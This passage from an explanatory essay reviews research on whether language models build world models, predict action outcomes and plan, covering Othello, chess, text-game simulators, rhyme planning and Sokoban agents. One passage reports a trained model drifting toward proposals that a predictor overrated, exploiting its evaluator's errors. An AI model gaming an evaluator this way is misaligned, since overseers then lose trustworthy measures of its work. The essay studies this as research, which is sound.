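where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its forces at the other points were poor.

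Next they trained it on force strengths from about 9,000 systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five laws, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that looks up the two most similar known states, given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

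The comparison is not quite fair to the network, because the force depends on a planet's mass, which cannot be worked out from positions alone when planets are tiny compared with their sun and don't affect each other. Under those conditions, a planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from every test system, which left distance as the only thing that varied within a system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal the masses. The resulting formula was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong. These controls make the result fairly convincing for this network.

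For worlds with a finite number of states, the researchers randomly labelled each state 0 or 1 and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs. They repeated this 100 times with new labels. One score measures how consistently the copies give the same answer to inputs in the same state, and the other measures how unrelated their answers are for inputs in different states. On both scores, 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

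The simplest such world is a row of positions where something moves left, moves right or stays. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each jump. Networks did well with two or three pads and worse as the row got longer. With five pads, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) always predicted legal moves but scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for telling them apart. LSTMs, an older design that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

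On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for one that had never trained on the game. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks merge states that allow the same next moves. The middle three of the five lily pads all allow every jump, so a network that predicts only legal jumps needs to know little more than whether the frog is at an end. The transformer likewise confused different Othello boards more easily when they had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they had different ones (0.63).

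Linear probes and edits had already found a representation of the board in similar networks, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the Othello network has none. Random labels are also an odd test, because a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar answers to similar boards, and here that counts against it. Training on the game clearly helped on more natural new tasks. After it, the transformer identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without it. Both sets of results make sense if the network represents the board in its activations but does not always use that representation when learning a new task from a few examples.

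A smaller experiment tested three of the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. The models could reason without a limit before predicting the rest. Because the masses are constant within a system, a model that guessed an inverse-square law would have had only one number to fit. Most of the predictions were poor. The models can surely recite Newton's law, so they failed to recognise that it applied. This is thin evidence, because the experiment used only five systems and one prompt. All three models also have successors.

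### Illegal chess moves

Mitchell and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, draw a general conclusion from failures of this kind. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025), Mitchell writes that the first Othello probes did not impress her, but she changed her mind when linear probes worked. She and her colleagues also tried to disprove that result and failed. She accepts that the model's internal representation of the board affects its output, but doubts that it is abstract. She compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. Someone who knows Othello could adapt quickly to a 10-by-10 board, but a model relying on many rules about particular squares could not. She concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

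Marcus argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models have no world models. By a world model he means a persistent, stable representation that a system keeps up to date, such as the board inside an ordinary chess program. His main example is chess. A model can get through the opening by repeating common sequences, but by the middle of a game the position is usually new, and models start to play illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its own king from the opposing queen. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who tested o3 and o4-mini in 2025, could force o3 into an illegal move within four or six moves.

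These games show that the models did not track the board reliably, at least when playing from text, but they don't show that training on text makes reliable tracking impossible. Marcus knew of no solid case of a recovered world model beyond Othello, but Karvonen had already recovered one from his chess network. That network was trained only on chess games, whereas chess makes up only a tiny part of a general model's training.

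Games against ChatGPT, o3 and o4-mini don't show whether the models of late 2026 still make such moves. The newest systems may have stopped making them, since they have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. But doing well on that benchmark does not require a model to track a chessboard from a long list of moves, so the improvement doesn't show that the errors are gone. A model with tools can also avoid the problem by letting a chess program keep track of the board, which improves its play but is no evidence about the model itself.

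### How much incoherence matters

The clearest limit on the Vafa results is that most of them come from small networks trained on one kind of sequence. Keyon Vafa told MIT that the group was asking only whether such systems "have done it so far", not what they could do. The Manhattan results varied a great deal with the training routes and somewhat with the design of the network, and a frontier model differs from these networks in both. It could therefore do better or worse than they did, because its training text resembles the championship games and shortest routes more than the random ones. People write about the situations that interest them rather than sampling law or medicine at random. Vafa's tests of general models gave results similar to those from the small networks, but GPT-4 and o3 are now old.

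Another reply is that people are incoherent too. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, written about early GPT models, argues that humans have world models only in the sense that their messy patterns of thought, when they work well, approximate one. Mitchell agrees that people probably mix abstract models with rules of thumb, but she thinks they rely more on the models because a brain with little working memory and energy cannot store millions of special cases. If so, a large network has less need to find compact rules, and its errors may turn up where a person would not expect them. Marcus holds machines to a higher standard than people. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, he writes that he has no interest in an "AGI" that can't do arithmetic and would not trust one with global infrastructure.

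The best-supported reply is that a partial model can be enough. Marcus accepts in principle that models need not be complete as long as they are stable, and he gives the example of ants, which find their way home by tracking little more than their own position. An article in Quanta Magazine calls the fragments that researchers find inside language models "hardly worthless", since a network can store enormous numbers of them. The random-walk network failed half its compression tests but still found its way when half its turns were forced. Whether a partial model is good enough depends on how far the task will stray from the training data, and good performance on ordinary cases is a poor guide to whether the model will be good enough on unusual ones. The shortest-route network was right 99% of the time on normal trips, but forcing one turn in a hundred ruined almost a third of its routes.

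## Predicting what an action will do

The Manhattan networks had to predict a driver's next turn, whereas the fourth claim is about predicting the state that results from a given action, perhaps one that nobody has tried. LeCun says that language models lack this ability, and others reply that they already have it.

### Language models as a special case

Dubois gives the most formal version of this reply. In his definition, a world model consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting distribution and a transition function $T$, which gives the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. A language model fits the definition if its state is the text so far and its only action is to add a token:

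$$S = V^*, \qquad A = V, \qquad T(s, a) = s \cdot a$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $V^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, and $s \cdot a$ is the text $s$ followed by the token $a$. Dubois concludes that language models are a restricted kind of world model. He thinks researchers can build more capable kinds by relaxing the restrictions one at a time, for example by training a network to predict several tokens ahead or its own next internal state.

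The mathematics is right, but it shows very little, because the program that runs the network appends the token, so $T$ would be the same for a network with random weights. Dubois notes that this transition is trivial and that all the content is in how the network chooses the next token. He has shown that one can describe a language model as a world model of its own text, which is different from predicting what happens to beakers or planets.

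A better argument starts from a log in which observations and actions alternate, such as a record of commands typed into a computer and the computer's replies. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole log is

$$P(o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_n, o_n) = P(o_0) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\, P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is an observation, $a_t$ an action, and $h_{t-1}$ everything in the log up to $o_{t-1}$. The factor $P(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ predicts which command the person will type. The factor $P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ predicts the computer's reply to a given command, which is the prediction LeCun asks for, with text as the state. As Zhu points out, training a network to predict every token of such logs trains it on both. If someone deletes a file and tries to open it ten commands later, the next line is an error message, and a network can predict it reliably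 only by taking the deletion into account.

This argument has two gaps. First, it shows that a perfect predictor of logs would predict the results of actions, but real networks are imperfect, and their training data has the fewest examples of actions that people rarely take. Second, the people in the logs choose their actions for reasons that the logs may omit. Suppose engineers restart a server only after checking on a separate screen that few people are using it. Every restart in the log then goes smoothly, and a network trained on the log will predict a smooth restart even at the busiest hour of the day.

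### Evidence that would separate prediction from repetition

LeCun objects that language models work by approximate retrieval. On this view, a model that continues "she dropped the glass" with "it shattered" is repeating how such passages usually go, without simulating the fall. A model that did simulate the fall would write the same words, so ordinary cases like this one can't show whether a model is simulating or retrieving.

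Tests with unusual actions can distinguish the two. If she drops the glass onto a mattress, or drops a glass that is already broken, the usual continuation is wrong. Holding the state fixed and varying the action also helps, because a system that mostly repeats typical text will tend to make similar predictions whatever the action is. The third kind of evidence is a long *rollout*, in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If the system loses track of a cup at step 3, the mistake carries over into every later step that involves the cup.

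### GPT-4 as the engine of a text game

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, ran the first large test of this kind. They used 31 small text games about everyday tasks and elementary science, such as boiling water or finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Their code recorded each game's state as a structured list of every object and its properties. At each step of a game's solution, they recorded the result of every valid action, most of which did not help solve the game. This gave 76,369 transitions, of which they used 2,954 to test GPT-4.

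Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the current state of a game, an action, a description of the game's rules and one or two worked examples from another game, and asked it to write out the next state. They separated the direct effect of an action from the changes that follow on their own. For example, turning on a tap changes the tap, and then water fills the cup below it.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Best accuracy when something changes |
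|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% |
| What then follows on its own | 49.7% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% |

GPT-4 was doing more than copying the old state, since a program that only did that would score zero on every row. It still got 54.1% of the combined transitions right without the rules in the prompt, so it wasn't relying entirely on them. But it often set the tap correctly and left the cup empty. Most of its errors involved properties that need arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperature or a camera's aperture. It made few errors on simple yes-or-no properties.

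Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was not a reliable simulator because, at 59.9% accuracy per step, its chance of getting ten steps in a row right is below 1%. That calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every step changes something and counts a whole step as wrong if one property of one irrelevant object is wrong. On the five games where GPT-4 did worst at predicting the direct effects of actions, it averaged 49% and people averaged 80% on the same transitions, but the people were four of the researchers.

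### Small models trained on logs

GPT-4 had no training on these games. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a language model improves when trained on logs of actions and their results. The researchers, a different group from those who studied Othello, used five text environments: ALFWorld, which has household tasks; SciWorld, which has simple science experiments; the TextWorld adventure games; WebShop, a simulated shopping site; and StableToolBench, where each action is a call to an online tool. An agent based on GPT-4o produced 40,000 to 70,000 logs for each of the first four, and a public dataset supplied 160,000 single calls for the last. The researchers kept failed attempts as well as successful ones. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict each of the environment's replies, and compared them with much larger models without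 this training.

The table shows the percentage of replies that each model predicted exactly, word for word.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
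| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on logs | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

Li and colleagues take the untrained models' scores as evidence that these models already encode how such environments work. The scores probably understate that knowledge. GPT-5's score on SciWorld almost quadrupled when it was given three examples, which can hardly have taught it much about science experiments. Much of what it learned from them must have been the environment's exact wording. The trained model's score is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it reflects learning both what happens and how the environment phrases it.

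The rollouts are more informative because they don't depend on wording. Li and colleagues had seven agents, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempt tasks both in the real environment and in a simulated one where the trained Qwen model wrote every reply. They then replayed the actions from the simulation in the real environment. If the simulation had drifted from reality, actions that solved the task in the simulation should fail when replayed. The figures are average success rates for the seven agents.

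| Environment | Acting in the real one | Acting in the simulation | Simulated actions, replayed in the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

In the three environments with fixed rules, agents that saw only predicted replies did almost as well as agents that saw real ones. Agents did worse in WebShop because the model had to invent the results of product searches, and it could not infer what the shop had in stock. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the success rate of the GPT-4o agent's actions, replayed in the real environment, rose from 56% of its normal rate to nearly 100%.

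The model was less accurate on unusual actions. Weaker agents, which wander more, also did worse on replay. GPT-4o mini solved every TextWorld task in the simulation, but only 69% of those solutions worked in the real game. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the training logs, which all came from GPT-4o. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, they replaced 4,000 GPT-4o logs with 1,000 from each of four agents. GPT-4o mini, which was not one of the four, then kept 81% of its real success rate on replay, up from 49%. The underlying success rates are low (10% and 6%), so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the worry that a predictor is unreliable about actions missing from its logs.

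There is also some evidence against memorisation. In ALFWorld, the simulated success rates stayed close to the real ones when the layout changed and when the rooms were of a type not seen in training. Training on several environments together also helped, particularly in TextWorld and WebShop. About 20,000 logs and a model of about 1.5 billion parameters were enough for the three environments with fixed rules, but accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 samples.

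Li and colleagues then tested whether the predictions helped an agent. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so an agent cannot undo a wrong purchase. They had the agent consult the trained model before each purchase and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-5's rose from 51% to 53.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 64%. More checks did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 33.3% of the time with two checks but 25.6% with fifty. On SciWorld, training a new agent on simulated logs worked about as well as training it on real ones. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Li and colleagues add that teaching an agent to predict outcomes before training it on the tasks gave a 15% gain on SciWorld.

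On LeCun's objection, these results are strong evidence that next-token training can produce models that predict well, in text, what an action will do. They are much weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, because the best predictions came from models trained on exactly the kind of data that LeCun says a world model needs. Most of these experiments also used one model to choose actions and a separate one to predict their effects.

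### Decisions made from a model's own predictions

An agent needs predictions that lead to good decisions, and more accurate predictions don't always do so. Suppose one action is worth 80 and another 100. Predicted values of 150 and 200 are far off but lead to the right choice, while predicted values of 95 and 90 are much closer but lead to the wrong one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, therefore argue that researchers should test predictions by the decisions they lead to, and at the states that matter for the task. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 31 games that Wang and colleagues had used, after writing a program to solve each one.

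The first experiment tested whether a model could follow a solution to its end. The real game ran the first part of a correct sequence of actions, and the model predicted the rest, which was a quarter of the sequence in the easiest setting and all of it in the hardest. The model then had to give the final score and say whether the game was over and whether it was won. Accuracy fell as the predicted part grew, as expected if errors accumulate. The length of a game mattered less than its subject, and GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller model was greatest where the task needed specialist knowledge.

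Yang and colleagues acknowledge a major weakness in this test. Every sequence was correct, so the model never had to recognise a failure. A model that assumed every plausible sequence of actions ends in victory would always get the last two answers right. Both models were far better at predicting that the game was over and won than at predicting the score. The test therefore can't rule out LeCun's explanation, because competent walkthroughs usually end in success.

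GPT-4o also suggested ten actions at each step, where there were typically 500 to 800 valid ones. In most games, its suggestions nearly always included the correct action. Accuracy was very low at a few critical steps, and these affected a game's difficulty more than its length did.

In the last test, the model chose an action, predicted the new state, chose the next action from that prediction, and continued without any contact with the game. Yang and colleagues then ran its whole list of actions in the real game. GPT-4o succeeded in some games, generally those with few steps left, but results varied more from game to game than in the separate tests. So a language model's own predictions can be good enough to act on for a while. This falls short of planning, because the model proposed only one action at each step and never compared the predicted results of two. Both models are also old by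 now, and some failures were only formatting errors.

### Teaching agents to predict outcomes

Developers can now train models for this ability directly instead of waiting for it to appear. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey published in June by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes many current agents as "largely reactive", a criticism close to LeCun's, and reviews dozens of attempts to change this. Some researchers first train an agent to predict what its environment will do next, then train it to succeed at tasks, so that what it learned about consequences remains in its weights. Others train the agent to write out the expected result of each candidate action before it chooses one. In one such system, Dyna-Mind, agents that simulated more accurately also solved more tasks. At large scale, Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 5 trillion tokens that included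 records of what programs did when they ran.

Training an agent to write plausible forecasts is easier than training it to make accurate ones. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a 2-billion-parameter agent on examples that contained written forecasts. Its forecasts looked right but had little to do with what happened next. The researchers concluded that training at this late stage can bring out an ability but is poor at creating one, so they introduced forecasts earlier in training. They took a large collection of agent logs, had a language model summarise what happened after a given step, and inserted that summary before the step, along with an estimated chance of success. Training on these logs required the agent to predict what would happen next from what had happened so far.

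A later stage rewarded accurate forecasts. One reward depended on whether key terms from the forecast turned up later in the log. Another scored the agent's stated confidence $q$ against the outcome $I$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

An agent that states 90% confidence gets 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails, so overconfidence is penalized. Zhang and colleagues report that the full procedure beat the other training methods they tried on search and mathematics tasks. Their early failure suggests that a fluent paragraph in an agent's reasoning about what will happen next may have no effect on what the agent does.

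Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used a language model to predict the results of AI experiments. They trained another model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal would have cost over $16 million, so the predictor estimated how much each change would help, using records of real experiments in its prompt. As training went on, Qwen3.8-27B drifted towards proposals that the predictor overrated. With a fixed set of records, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

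Lin and colleagues fixed this by regularly running the top-rated proposals for real and adding the results to the predictor's records. On new tasks involving ordinary next-token models, the trained model's proposals then reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for the larger GPT-6-sol. Even so, 39% of the trained model's proposals made the target model worse. This is a practical example of the unusual-actions problem. An agent that optimises against a predictor will find the actions the predictor is wrong about, and only real results can correct the predictor.

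Othello-GPT was interesting because nobody had trained it to represent a board. When developers deliberately train agents on outcomes, success no longer shows what text prediction produces by itself, and failure by a model without that training is weak evidence about what the next product will do. The useful questions are then how far the trained ability extends beyond the training environments and how quickly it degrades when an agent starts to act on it.

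### Text environments and the physical world

Scoring predictions by matching text can make them look worse or better than they are. A correct paraphrase counts as an error, which is why Li and colleagues call their TextWorld figures a lower bound. A bad prediction can also score well, as in the survey's example of a predicted shopping page that closely resembles the real one but lacks the product the agent was looking for. One recent method, BehR, therefore scores a predicted state by whether another agent would take the same next action after it as after the real one.

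People are harder to simulate accurately than shops. According to the survey, agents succeeded much less often in tests when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations played the user than when GPT-4o did, apparently because GPT-4o was too cooperative.

All these environments also describe the world in words or discrete records, such as whether a door is open or a page has loaded. Physical processes such as heating, pouring and collision vary continuously, and GPT-4's trouble with temperatures is a small sign that text may represent them poorly. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues also gave the trained simulator a full description of the initial state, including things the agent couldn't see, which a robot wouldn't have. LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, so results from text versions of household games are weaker evidence against his view than results from robots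 or video would be.

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. Dubois estimates that researchers have about a billion recorded samples of an observation, an action and the observation that followed, compared with about ten trillion tokens of internet text. He accepts that current language models fall short of the systems LeCun wants, which would plan using predictions in an abstract state space. He and LeCun disagree over whether researchers must abandon language models to build such systems or can extend them.

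## Planning inside the network and in written reasoning

A system can predict an action's effects without using the prediction to choose an action, as the separate simulators did in most of the text-environment experiments. A language model that does both could weigh alternatives in its activations before it outputs a token, or write them out in a chain of thought and choose among them there. Researchers can read a chain of thought, but they need probes and interventions to find a plan in the activations.

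### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model's activations comes from a poem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing plausible words one at a time and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

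To find out, the group trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude in a form that people can interpret. This network has 30 million *features*, which are artificial neurons that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits. The group traced which features contributed to each word of the poem. Because the tracing describes the second network rather than Claude itself, they treated the results as hypotheses and tested them by editing the same features in Claude.

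The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back to the line break after the first line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model had written any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, because the "rabbit" features had been raising the probability of "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

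The group then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", trying this at each token of the prompt. This changed the final word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model originally ended the next line with "peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

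These edits are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents a word several tokens before writing it, and that this representation shapes the words in between. They are weaker evidence that the model plans by comparing predicted results. It represented two candidate endings at once, but the study does not show that it worked out how a line with each ending would go and preferred one. It may have picked an ending by association and then written towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. They describe their cases as existence proofs, and say that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

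### Smaller open models look the rhyme up late

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude, so researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) begin with a stricter definition of planning. A model's representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, which they call *forward planning*, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call *backward planning*. They require causation because a probe could predict what a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on will print ten steps later, although the program plans nothing. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.

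Their simplest test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably predicted "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always predicted "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. In models that had failed, multiplying the same features by five made a correct "an" much more likely. The models therefore plan in this sense, but only one word ahead.

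Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines and asked them to complete the couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It typically began the second line without much of a plan. Features that detect an approaching line ending then made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound.

They then replaced the features for that sound with features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features do causally affect the later word. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the line each model wrote with this steering and from the line it wrote without it, then had the model complete both while steering towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier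 words written under steering had not made that rhyme more likely.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested for planning at the line break in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. He added a feature for a rhyming word at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. They used the added word as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Because his method for finding features differed from Anthropic's and might have missed those that represent a plan, he also replaced all of the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 lines when he changed nothing. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition on the Claude finding, not a refutation. The result fits Hanna and Ameisen's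 account, because a model that looks up the rhyme when it needs it does not need a plan at the line break.

Other work on open models finds more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters plan implicitly, including by choosing words in the middle of the line that lead towards the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that probes can read the coming rhyme best at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and the pattern suggests that larger models develop this ability. But the last word of the first line determines which words rhyme with it, so a probe could succeed there in a model that never plans.

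The evidence that models plan a whole line therefore comes mostly from one 2024 model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why small models might not learn to do it. In ordinary training the network always receives the correct previous words, so it never has to continue a line that it has written badly itself. When reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, poor preparation lowers its reward. The largest current models have had much more of this training than Qwen3, so they may well plan further ahead.

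### Look-ahead in a chess network

Games give a cleaner test, because researchers know which future moves are best. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search through many lines of play, but the researchers used the network alone, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. The network receives the board directly, so unlike Karvonen's chess network it does not have to reconstruct the position from text.

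The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who looked only at the first move would think White had lost the knight for nothing.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed one detail of a position, such as removing a piece, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for one square at a time into the run on the original position. If the network looks ahead, the square where White's rook will land should affect its choice of knight move. In layer 10, copying the activations for such a square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to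 lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55.

They also found a component in layer 12 that passes information from the landing square of this later move to the landing square of the first one. Setting just one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the later landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

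Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. They do not show that it compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues call search and did not test. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult positions, so the network may handle most positions without looking ahead.

The network can represent the right line and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final output did not. These puzzles showed all the signs of look-ahead, but the late layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. The network also estimates who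 will win, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. When the researchers steered it away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Judging the network only by its moves would therefore underestimate what it had computed.

### A Sokoban agent that revises its plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or search program. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries its activations forward in time, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move.

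Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square of the maze, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows on the maze, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that a wall or box made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans improved as it waited.

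They then built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and edited its plans by adding activations that marked the short path as unused and the first square of the long path as the way to go. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. In another 200 levels they edited the route for a box, and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

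Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The edits show that this agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which a bad route disappears. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provide some of the missing evidence. They analyzed a recurrent Sokoban network and found that some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of an action-conditioned model. The network uses these connections to extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

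These game networks show that a network can learn to plan without anyone building planning into it. It is less clear how much they imply about language models. Leela's network learned to reproduce the choices of a search program, so its training rewarded it for compressing the results of search. The Sokoban agent played hundreds of millions of moves in a game where bad moves often can't be undone. Both networks also see the full state of a small grid with fixed rules, which a language model reading ordinary text does not. Jenner and colleagues say their results do not allow immediate conclusions about language models. Language models do have a counterpart to the Sokoban agent's ability to use extra time, since they can write more tokens before they answer.

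### One model as simulator and searcher

Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, turned written reasoning into an explicit search. They tested it on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. They used one prompt to ask LLaMA, an open model with 33 billion parameters, for possible moves from the current arrangement, and another to ask it to write the arrangement that a given move would produce.

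A conventional program, Monte Carlo tree search, organised the answers into a tree. At each arrangement $s$ it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score of the lines that have passed through that move, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the arrangement and tried the move, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The second term is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, so the program keeps returning to neglected alternatives. The scores came partly from the model's own judgement of each move. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returned the best line it had found.

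With this method, LLaMA solved a third more puzzles than the much stronger GPT-4 did with an ordinary chain of thought. The system plans, since it picks moves based on the arrangements it predicts, but the researchers wrote the part that compares alternatives. The result shows that LLaMA could predict the effects of moves well enough to support planning in small puzzles, but not whether it could have organised the search itself.

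Reasoning models now attempt this without a separate program. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, in which they often try an approach, reject it and try another. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised routes with the "aha moments" in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, corrects itself.

### The same puzzle with different names

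Kambhampati attributes the success of language models to approximate retrieval. He and Karthik Valmeekam developed PlanBench to test whether models can plan without help. A program checks every plan, so a plausible but impossible one counts as wrong. The following Blocksworld puzzle shows why looking ahead matters. Block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Starting by putting B on C buries A at the bottom, while freeing A and putting it on B leaves B stuck under A. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

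PlanBench also includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A planning program solves both versions equally easily. A model that relies on having read many discussions of stacked blocks should do much worse on the renamed one.

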